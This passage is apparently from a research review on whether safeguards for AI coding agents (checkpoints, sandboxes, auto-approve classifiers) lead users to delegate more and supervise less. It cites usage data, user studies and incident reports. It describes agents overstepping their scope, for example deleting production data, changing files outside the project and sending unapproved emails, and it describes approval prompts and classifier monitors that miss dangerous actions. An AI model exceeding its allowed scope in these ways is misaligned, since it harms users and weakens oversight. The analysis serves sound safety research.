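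Of the people who viewed the task, 22% ran the program when the payment was one cent, and 43% did when it was one dollar. Over the five weeks, 965 people ran it. For a random half of the downloads, the program also asked for administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows display a warning asking for permission. The warning had no significant effect on how many people ran the program. This matches the interface designers' complaint that people click through confirmation boxes, although some participants had an older version of Windows that never showed the warning.

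Higher pay also attracted more cautious people. Participants who were paid at least 50 cents rated programs from Mechanical Turk as more dangerous than lower-paid participants did, and were more likely to have an up-to-date version of Windows. They still ran the program, and Christin and colleagues suggest that some of them felt safe because they kept their computers in good order.

At least 17 of the 965, or 1.8%, ran the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can serve as a sandbox. Some may have done so as a precaution, which would be a sensible way to take a job that was otherwise too risky. But Christin and colleagues note that they may equally have been Mac or Linux users who needed Windows for the task. The experiment also didn't record which of the people who turned the job down had a virtual machine, so it can't show whether having one made people more willing to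 accept.

The result that looks most like risk compensation is that 17.6% of participants with security software also had malware, compared with 11.6% of those without it. Christin and colleagues cite Peltzman and suggest that people with security software take more risks because they trust it to protect them fully.

This is weak evidence for the conclusion because the experiment varied the payment and the warning but not the security software. People may install security software after an infection, or because they already visit risky sites. Christin and colleagues identified programs only by name and thought some of the supposed security software was probably malware in disguise, which alone could create a link between security software and infection.

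Their observations of online forums are more convincing evidence of how people misjudge protection. Workers there rated the task as legitimate partly because their antivirus software hadn't flagged it. Antivirus software generally looks for known threats, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that a new program is safe. An agent user makes the same kind of mistake if she concludes that a command is safe because the sandbox gave no warning.

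### An early test of language models

A language model that decides how much risk to take on a user's behalf might also respond to protection. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including risk compensation. For each bias, they wrote control and treatment versions of a decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. They then used GPT-4o to generate 30,000 tests by fitting these templates to 200 management scenarios, such as a manager at a drug company deciding whether to begin the next phase of a trial.

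Each model answered the two versions separately, reasoning freely before it picked an option on a scale. The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the gap between the two answers relative to the larger one. On a seven-point scale, for example, answers of 4 and 6 would give a score of about 0.33 or −0.33, depending on the direction. Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models.

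This paired design avoids the practice effects that complicate experiments on people, because the model doesn't remember the first version when it answers the second. For the same reason, the design can't detect compensation that develops through experience. It also can't show on its own whether a model that becomes more willing to act is biased, because the model may be reasoning correctly if the safeguard lowers the action's risk.

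The models date from 2024 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. They only chose between written options in imagined business decisions. The results therefore don't show whether a current agent deletes files more readily when it knows a checkpoint exists. To test that, researchers would have to observe what the agent does.

### From drivers to agent users

The experiments are good evidence that people sometimes compensate. They are much less useful for predicting how much an agent user will compensate, partly because most of them fixed how much of the activity people did. Streff's students all drove 30 laps, and Janssen's motorway drivers all followed the same route. They could drive less carefully, but they couldn't respond to a seat belt by driving twice as far. A programmer with checkpoints can easily give her agent twice as many tasks, and in the elasticity model,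 most of the added out-of-scope harm comes from this increase in tasks.

She also has many more ways to compensate than someone choosing a speed on a screen. Levelt makes a similar point about driving, where people can trade safety for many different benefits, and recommends measuring either accidents as a whole or as many kinds of behaviour as possible. An experiment that recorded only how often people clicked "approve" could miss most of the change in their behaviour.

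The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Streff's track had a fence, the go-kart had a safety rail, and he suspected that students didn't believe a university would let them get hurt. People who already feel safe have little reason to respond to a belt, which would make compensation look smaller than it is. But students may also take risks for fun that they wouldn't take with a company's database.

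The harm is different too. Seat belts and helmets protect a person's own body, which most people have strong reasons to look after regardless of their equipment. A programmer whose file is damaged loses an hour of work, so she may be quicker to trade that kind of safety for speed. Janssen's driving game is closer to her situation because players lost money, but they bore every loss themselves. None of these experiments measured whether people became more willing to put others at risk, as a user does when her agent handles customers' data.

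Streff proposed an experiment that would suit agents better than the one he ran. Drivers would earn more money for going faster but pay a fine whenever they strayed from the middle of the track, and the researcher would then give them tyres with better grip. A version for agents could pay programmers for finished tasks, charge them for damage and, partway through the experiment, give a random half of them checkpoints. It would have to let them choose how many tasks to hand to the agent, and include some actions that a checkpoint can't reverse, such as sending an email. The researcher could then see whether programmers with checkpoints also check the emails less carefully.

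## Usage data and design statements from deployed agents

The companies that make agents are best placed to run an experiment like this because they can already record what their users allow. So far, they have mostly published descriptive figures and announcements about the purpose of each safeguard.

### What developers want users to do with protection

Developers openly present protection as a reason to grant agents more autonomy. When Anthropic launched checkpoints in September 2025, it invited users to attempt more ambitious tasks and recommended combining checkpoints with background tasks and subagents, although checkpoints usually miss subagents' edits. In 2026, Anthropic told engineers that they could relax oversight inside a tight perimeter, and gave the example of a container built to let the agent run unattended.

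Other companies make similar offers. Replit's *Version control* calls checkpoints a safety net that lets users "experiment confidently". Docker, which sells sandboxes for other companies' agents, promises that users can give directions, step away and come back to finished code. One section of its case is headed "You Stop Worrying About Damage".

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), describes a system in which a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. They write that the system makes the company more confident about running long tasks unattended. Gomes and McPeak describe a similar reviewer at Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* and argue that agents need "a healthy level of autonomy" to be productive.

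If users grant agents more autonomy once they have these safeguards, they are doing what the designers hoped. But the statements are marketing, and they don't show how many users took the advice or whether harm increased. The vaguer statements could also lead users to overestimate what a safeguard covers.

Developers can also relax oversight selectively. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe enough to run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check, because users can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. If the classifier works well, the agent gets more autonomy mainly where users can reverse its mistakes.

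### How much supervision the prompts provided

The same Anthropic article reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%.

The approval rate can be high even when users are careful. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 97. The rate could also rise because the agent improves or because the users who reject the most commands switch to another mode. Anthropic contrasts the 3% of commands that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject, but users may often reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

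Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Each tester coded in a test environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

These figures imply that users lose little protection when they drop the prompts. If people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, removing the prompts increases the number that run by about 16%. If they stop only 5%, the increase is about 5%. A sandbox that replaces the prompts therefore only has to prevent a little harm to make the average user safer, as long as she doesn't also give the agent far more to do.

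The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. People may be more careful with their own database. The average also obscures anyone who does read each prompt. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person, since its classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions in an earlier test. That test included only 52 dangerous actions, all from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

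Many users had already removed most of their approval prompts, so a new sandbox could do little to reduce their supervision further. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns approval prompts off.

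Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They attribute this to annoyance. Users who tire of interruptions switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. This is nearly the opposite of risk compensation, because these users give up protection to gain autonomy. A sandbox that interrupts less might keep some of them from switching.

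People also approve more readily as they get used to an agent, whatever safeguards they have. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes the study *Habituation at the Gate*, which covered more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments. They may have grown careless or learned that the agent was usually right. A company that introduced checkpoints during the same period could easily have attributed these changes to the checkpoints.

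### Why fewer prompts may not mean less care

Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. The figure comes from internal testing, according to *Claude Code sandboxing* (learn-anthropic.pages.dev). Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026). Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

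Trębacz and colleagues illustrate that last figure with 10,000 Codex actions from inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within its sandbox, where it didn't need approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of those 7 cases and had to stop and ask the user in the other 3.

None of these reductions in prompts required users to change their attitude. Anthropic describes the sandbox as a way to set boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command, so a user who used to read every prompt will see roughly the same drop as one who approved them all without reading. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* also points users who want to keep the prompts to a setting that asks before every action.

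A researcher could test whether users have become less careful by looking at the approval prompts that remain after a sandbox is introduced. Suppose a programmer used to see 100 prompts a week and reject 3, and the sandbox removes 84 harmless ones. If she is as careful as before, she still rejects 3, which is now 19% of the remaining 16. If she rejects only 3% of them, she stops about one bad command every two weeks instead of three a week, although her approval rate is still 97%. This calculation assumes that the removed prompts were all harmless, so the researcher would also need to know what they were for.

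Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade how serious any harm was. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

This comparison is encouraging because it includes harm that checkpoints can't reverse, but it doesn't measure the rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the real flagging rates. People also chose their mode, and those who kept manual approval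 may have been doing riskier work.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted by the user.

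Interruptions did not fall as users gained experience, which suggests that experienced users were not simply paying less attention. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a user who approves every step can say no at the next prompt and has little need to interrupt. Once she turns prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent before it finishes.

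For the same reason, the rise in interruptions doesn't show that she supervises as much as before. One interruption may have replaced a dozen rejections, and each turn may also contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. The study rated people's expertise at the task, not their experience with Claude Code. But if new and experienced users in the interruption data differed by as much, new users would interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133.

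Users also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to carry on alone in 7%. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for approval when a harmful action is quick. The programmer can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of the order form, then roll back its edits. If the agent emails the wrong customer, she will probably see the message only after it has gone. Readers can't tell from an overall interruption rate whether users still require approval for actions like that. Anthropic has written that monitoring depends on the user being technical and attentive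 enough to notice when the agent goes off track, and is much less likely to work with several agents at once.

Some supervision has also moved to the agent. Claude Code stops to ask questions over twice as frequently when the work is very complex as when it is very simple, and in complex work its questions outnumber users' interruptions. But only 11% of its stops are to get approval before acting, while 35% are to offer a choice between approaches.

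### Why the timing doesn't isolate checkpoints

The data can't show whether checkpoints caused the rise in auto-approve from 20% to 40%, because both figures describe people with the same protection. The sample covers Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025, ten days before checkpoints launched, so almost all of them had checkpoints nearly from the start.

This pattern would appear if users slowly came to trust checkpoints, but also if they learned that the agent rarely made mistakes, or if they took a while to discover the approval setting. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so new users who wanted to give the agent more autonomy had to change that setting first.

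The experienced users are also a select group. Someone who signed up on the first day would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared in February 2026. People who use an agent that heavily may have already wanted more autonomy when they started, and users who lost a database early on may have quit. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first session to their 750th.

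The launch changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of checkpoints. Anthropic released them on the same day as a VS Code extension, a new terminal interface and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became the default model. It also promoted subagents and background tasks in the same announcement. A better model alone could lead a sensible user to hand over bigger tasks.

The data on the longest turns have the same problem. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The series has almost no data from before checkpoints, and the sandbox was released in October, during the rise.

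Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, and infers that better models can't be the whole explanation. That is probably right, though better models could also produce a smooth increase, because users take time to discover what a new model can do and a seven-day average blurs sudden jumps. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that this was partly because the number of users doubled. If so, a change in the mix of users can change the figure without any change in protection.

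Anthropic's internal Claude Code users intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users who have less to correct will intervene less often, even if they watch the agent just as closely.

OpenAI reports similar growth in Codex, which has different safeguards. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 about a quarter of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI attributes the growth to stronger models and new features. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily users inside OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day across several agents.

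Nobody can watch 60 hours of work in a day, so these users must either check only the results or leave some of the work unchecked. Vorwerck (2026), writing from the developer's side in *Running auto mode in production*, says that reviewing each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

People also use agents for different work than they did a year ago. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. Deploying software is more likely than fixing a local file to affect things that a checkpoint can't restore. Out-of-scope harm could therefore have risen over those months even if no one had changed their behavior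 in response to a safeguard.

Defaults have also changed since then. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. Measured autonomy would jump sharply that month, mostly among users who had not chosen a mode themselves.

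### How much of the work is irreversible

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, whereas q in the elasticity model is a share of expected harm. If an irreversible action carries 10 times the expected harm of any other action, irreversible actions account for about 7% of expected harm, and if it carries 100 times as much, they account for about 45%. Nobody has published an estimate of that ratio.

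The share of actions that a checkpoint doesn't cover could also be much larger than 0.8%, since some actions count as reversible only because something else, such as a database backup, can undo them.

The estimates depend on how Claude interpreted each call in context. Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for involvement as upper limits. Agents that make long series of file edits also contribute more calls to the sample than agents that finish in a few steps. This probably makes irreversible actions look rarer than they would in a sample of tasks.

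People seem to be less involved in more complex work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because experienced users bring harder tasks. The study doesn't report whether people stay more involved when an action is irreversible, which would be the most relevant figure for risk compensation.

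### A field test that could settle the question

Anthropic's release of auto mode came close to providing a useful comparison. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Team customers got it first, in March 2026, and it became generally available in July. In August it became the default on some plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. A researcher could compare how much each group changed:

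effect = (Team after − Team before) − (Enterprise after − Enterprise before)

Subtracting the Enterprise change removes the effect of other changes, such as a new model, only if they affected both groups equally. Large companies may respond more slowly to a new model. Auto mode also removes approval prompts when it adds protection, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of both.

Random assignment could separate users' response to protection from the effect of the developer's default settings. One group would keep approval prompts and have no sandbox, a second would have the sandbox with the prompts still on, and a third would have the sandbox with most prompts off. All three would use the same model and be free to change their settings. Comparing the first two groups would show the response to protection, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the default.

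Because checkpoints are now standard, companies may not want to withhold them from anyone. They could instead give a random half of users broader checkpoints, for example ones that also cover files changed by shell commands. Nobody would lose protection, and the test would show whether better undo leads people to delegate more to their agents. Assigning whole teams would be safer than assigning individuals, because one person's agent can damage a colleague's work.

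The researchers would need to measure autonomy, review effort and out-of-scope harm for each task. Autonomy is the easiest to measure, since the software already records how many actions the agent takes without approval and how long it runs. To measure review effort, which is harder, they could record which changes the user opens and for how long, and occasionally swap in a dangerous-looking prompt that can't do anything, as Anthropic did with its testers. Out-of-scope harm would include leaked credentials, messages to the wrong people and damage to production systems.

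They would also have to count tasks, since total harm can rise while harm per task stays the same. They should report supervision of emails and payments separately from supervision of file edits, because an average across all actions would make users who relax only about file edits look careless about emails and payments too.

Detecting rare harms takes a large test. Suppose one task in a thousand normally leaks a credential. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% significance level, a test would need about 23,500 tasks in each group. To detect a 20% increase, it would need about 430,000 in each, and more if leaks cluster among a few users. Anthropic's study of expertise already covered about 400,000 sessions, so a large developer could run a test this size, but few outside researchers could. The test should also run for at least several months so that users' habits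 can settle.

Some of the necessary records already exist. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combined Claude Code's activity logs with GitHub data to study how autonomy relates to productivity. Neither source would show leaks or misdirected emails, so a company would have to add its own security and customer-service records.

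## User studies and surveys on delegation and reversibility

Usage logs record what people let an agent do but not why. Someone who turns on auto-approve may never have thought about what she can undo. So researchers have started to ask users about their reasons and to watch them in small studies.

These studies bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that people treat irreversible tasks differently from reversible ones. Risk compensation requires the more specific claim that people allow an agent more when the same task becomes reversible. The first claim can be true without the second, for example if a user insists on approving every email but pays no attention to whether she has checkpoints. The third claim is that people know what they can reverse, and whether risk compensation is dangerous depends partly on whether they do.

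### How people rate irreversible tasks

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. Their tasks were to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which file to submit as a final assignment. After each task, they rated the agent on five-point scales, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

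The students' wish to be asked averaged 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the others, while trust fell to 3.10 from about 3.9. OpenClaw had sent the email without a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. One student thought the agent should have stopped for a review, despite having told it to send the email.

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people react to actions that are irreversible and visible to others, rather than to high stakes alone. The assignment check had the highest stakes, yet students felt the least need for approval there. But the agent only named a file and didn't submit the assignment, so the student could inspect the file before using it. The email was therefore the agent's only irreversible action, and students may have been reacting to the missing preview or to knowing that a professor would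 read it.

The students also never chose how much autonomy to grant. They rated an agent that had already acted, and their ratings of how much supervision it needed didn't differ significantly between tasks.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found similar caution among software practitioners. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, they interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Almost all of the 107 were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23% said they would never allow it. Deletion is an imperfect stand-in for irreversibility because Git can restore many deleted files.

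According to *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), whether a shopping agent should buy something without asking depends on reversibility, price, urgency and how much warrant it has for the purchase. People differ on when an agent may buy without asking, and current models often go beyond what people would allow. These findings still need testing on people's own purchase histories and in live shops.

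### What people do when they have a choice

*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) recorded behaviour instead of opinions as 73 students completed 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts, users and roles. One group had only the ordinary interface, another could also use a chat agent, and a third was told to use the agent as much as possible.

Students sent the agent an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task, the same as for reading tasks, and 0.25 per update. This gives no sign that they were wary of delegating destructive work. The differences between types of task could be due to chance, while differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the agent.

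This is weak evidence that people ignore reversibility. Dizon and colleagues call the result inconclusive, since message counts don't show whether a request was careful. Only 25 students could choose freely between the agent and the ordinary interface, and only three of the tasks were deletions. The students also had to delete the record either way, and doing it by hand would have been just as irreversible. The only extra risk in delegating was that the agent might delete the wrong thing.

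In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested permission decisions closer to everyday ones. 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

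The people who set rules seemed cautious, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. About 60% of the actions that overstepped their requests (148) still went ahead, and users had personally approved 133 of those. Their rate of blocking such actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on each action individually.

The rule-setters also approved overstepping actions at the highest rate of the three groups. They may have felt that their rules had already protected them, which would be a form of risk compensation. But the three designs differed in several ways, so Yan's comparison can't establish that this was the reason. It does show that people can want to be asked before an agent acts and still approve actions that overstep. The students who disliked OpenClaw's unapproved email might also have approved most bad emails if asked.

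Professional developers report a similar gap. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Across the whole sample, the share who often did this was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

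Many developers may therefore check most carefully where mistakes are easiest to reverse, since Git can usually restore code but can't undo a request to an outside service. Some of these approvals are surely reasonable because an agent often uses the internet only to read documentation, but the survey didn't separate such requests from ones that send an email or make a payment.

As in the student study, much depended on the person. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while the type of work explained only 2%. But Wu and colleagues divided the work into activities such as testing and planning, which don't closely match what a user can undo.

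### Whether a safety net leads people to allow more

A direct test of risk compensation would keep the task the same and change only whether the user can undo it. Comparing an email with a schedule doesn't do this, because they differ in much more than reversibility. The closest evidence is people's descriptions of their own habits.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent ran in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox. They gave it more freedom inside the sandbox but wanted to approve actions outside it. This is risk compensation, but it is selective and need not increase harm outside the sandbox. Similarly, 59% of survey respondents said they would never let an agent access their email or other personal information.

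There is less evidence that people accept changes unread because they have version control. One interviewee relied on Git and backups to recover from mistakes, but still questioned an agent's requests to delete files and preferred to delete them by hand. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers don't "vibe code", which means trusting the AI instead of carefully reviewing its work.

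People also skip reviews for reasons unrelated to undo. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the generated code and shipped it once it passed a test.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 34 (19%) mentioned ways to limit or undo damage, such as rollback, checkpoints and sandboxes, and 66% mentioned greater reliability. The 19% probably understates the effect of undo, because the question was open-ended and developers had to think of undo themselves. Those who already had checkpoints may also have seen no reason to ask for them.

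The same survey found no significant link between the autonomy developers granted and the safeguards they used, in any of 110 combinations of activity and safeguard. Safeguards could still lead developers to grant more autonomy without such a link appearing, because cautious people may both use more safeguards and grant less autonomy. Comparing habitual belt wearers with non-wearers would have hidden the effect in Janssen's experiment in the same way. Some of the safeguards, such as requiring approval before risky actions, also restrict autonomy directly.

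### Delegating again after a failure

Easy recovery might also make people more willing to delegate after something has gone wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to identify 23 types of failure, then asked 73 experienced users to rate five each. On a five-point scale, users who had experienced a type of failure were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also rated it 0.60 points less serious.

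One participant described an agent that had overstepped its authority. The participant used Git to inspect and discard all of the agent's changes, and made the fix by hand. The participant rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but also started giving the agent clearer limits and reviewing its changes before committing them.

Mittal and colleagues point to earlier research in which people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Selection could also explain the result, because users who gave up on agents after a bad failure would not appear in a sample of frequent users, and those who kept using them may have had milder versions of each failure.

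*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found instead that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. Both findings could be right if people become cautious immediately after a mistake and relax once they learn to handle such mistakes. Researchers would need to follow the same users for months to check this.

Users also learn more from some failures than from others. Among the 23 types, participants tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). Only 1 of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, as far as they knew.

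### How the builders of agents use recovery

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents for other people. The developers described restricting agents much more often than providing undo. Fifteen had made their agents more predictable with measures such as fixed workflows or limited response formats, eight had restricted their agents' tools and environment, and seven had a person approve or revise their agents' actions. In one product, the agent asked for confirmation before deleting a policy.

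Some developers designed actions so that users could reverse them. One said that "whatever the agent does can be undone", but acknowledged that this isn't possible for every action an agent might take.

Twelve of the 35 interviewees described a trade-off between restricting the agent to reduce risk and keeping it useful. A team with better recovery might be tempted to remove some restrictions, but the interviews don't show that teams do this.

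Developers who trusted the model, tools or safeguards involved tended to give the associated risk a lower priority. One developer gave high priority to leaks of company data because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Shifting effort from well-protected harms to poorly protected ones is sensible, but it works only if developers judge the protection correctly.

### Whether people know what they can undo

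Researchers could directly test whether users understand checkpoints by asking them what one will restore, then restoring it and comparing the result with their answers. Existing studies mostly measure how confident people are about agents in general. Salerno and colleagues found that 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent.

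People need to know what changed before they can know what they can undo. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to work on one project, and it changed other projects too. Another couldn't tell what subagents were doing.

Waghmare and Sufi argue that an undo command doesn't justify autonomy unless someone has verified that the recovery works and protects later changes.

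The table shows how far each study tests the three claims.

| Study | People treat irreversible tasks differently | People allow more once a task is reversible | People know what they can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally and colleagues | Tested with ratings, but only one irreversible action | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dizon and colleagues | Tested with behaviour; inconclusive | Not tested | Not tested |
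| Yan | Rules and approvals for consequential actions, without isolating reversibility | Not tested | Not tested |
| Salerno and colleagues | Self-reports | Self-reports about isolated environments | Self-rated understanding of agents in general |
| Wu and colleagues | Self-reports by type of action | Self-reports about what would increase autonomy | Not tested |
| Mittal and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested; measured willingness after failures | Not tested; measured how noticeable failures seemed |
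| Lee and colleagues | Developers' accounts of their designs | Not tested | Not tested, though some developers described limits |

### Why the answers may not predict daily use

The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation than the small number of students. With 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for how much they wanted to approve the email runs from about 4.3 to the top of the scale, which is precise enough. But one email to a professor doesn't establish how people would treat payments or a production database. The students also did the tasks in the same order, so their reactions may partly depend on when the email came up.

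The participants were also new to this kind of agent, and each session lasted about 45 minutes. A user who wants to check the first email may no longer read them by the hundredth. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and in Anthropic's data, experienced users turn on full auto-approve about twice as often as new ones.

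The students knew that the documents were made up and that the email would go to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues expect people to be more cautious when the consequences are real, which is plausible for a first email to a real professor. But real work also involves deadlines and repetition, which could easily make people less cautious.

People's descriptions of their own caution are also unreliable. In the practitioners' survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Wu and colleagues still found this gap after controlling for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about the risks evidently doesn't guarantee care, although people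 who let agents do more may also encounter more problems.

Researchers could test whether users are as cautious as they say by asking them which actions they would want to approve, then comparing their answers with several months of their approval logs.

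## Incident reports: what went wrong inside and outside the protection

Incident reports show what people let an agent do when real work was at stake, which surveys and short studies can't. A detailed report also shows which safeguards the user had and what those safeguards failed to cover.

### 290 public reports

The largest collection comes from Zhong and colleagues, who gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. About a third of the reports concerned Claude Code and a fifth Codex. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

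Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm to someone, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 point out a flaw without showing any harm from it. The figures on impact cover only the 207 reports in the first two groups. The researchers developed their labels by hand on 100 reports. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

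Zhong and colleagues could tell where the harm occurred in 205 of the 207 reports. In 42% of those, it reached beyond the project the agent was working on: to system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets such as passwords in 13%. They could tell how recoverable the damage was in 180 reports. It was at least partly permanent in 40% of these, easy to reverse in 31% (with one Git command, for example) and reversible only with a lot of work in 29%.

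Most checkpoints miss a project file that the agent deletes with a shell command, but they may cover a settings file outside the project that it changes with an editing tool, so harm outside the project is not the same as harm outside a checkpoint. The 40% figure doesn't measure out-of-scope harm, because it includes people who lost work they hadn't committed to Git and personal files they had never backed up.

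Both figures are shares of published complaints, not accident rates. Someone who restores a broken file in ten seconds rarely writes about it. If people are ten times as likely to report a permanent loss as a recoverable one, permanent losses could make up 40% of the reports but only about 6% of the accidents. Leaks that nobody discovers also go unreported, which biases the figures the other way.

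Auto-approve played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28%. By June 2026, a similar share of interactive Claude Code sessions, about a quarter, were starting with approval prompts turned off. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, but the 28% is no evidence that auto-approve makes accidents more likely. Zhong and colleagues attribute the use of auto-approve to approval fatigue, and they didn't label whether a user also felt protected by a checkpoint.

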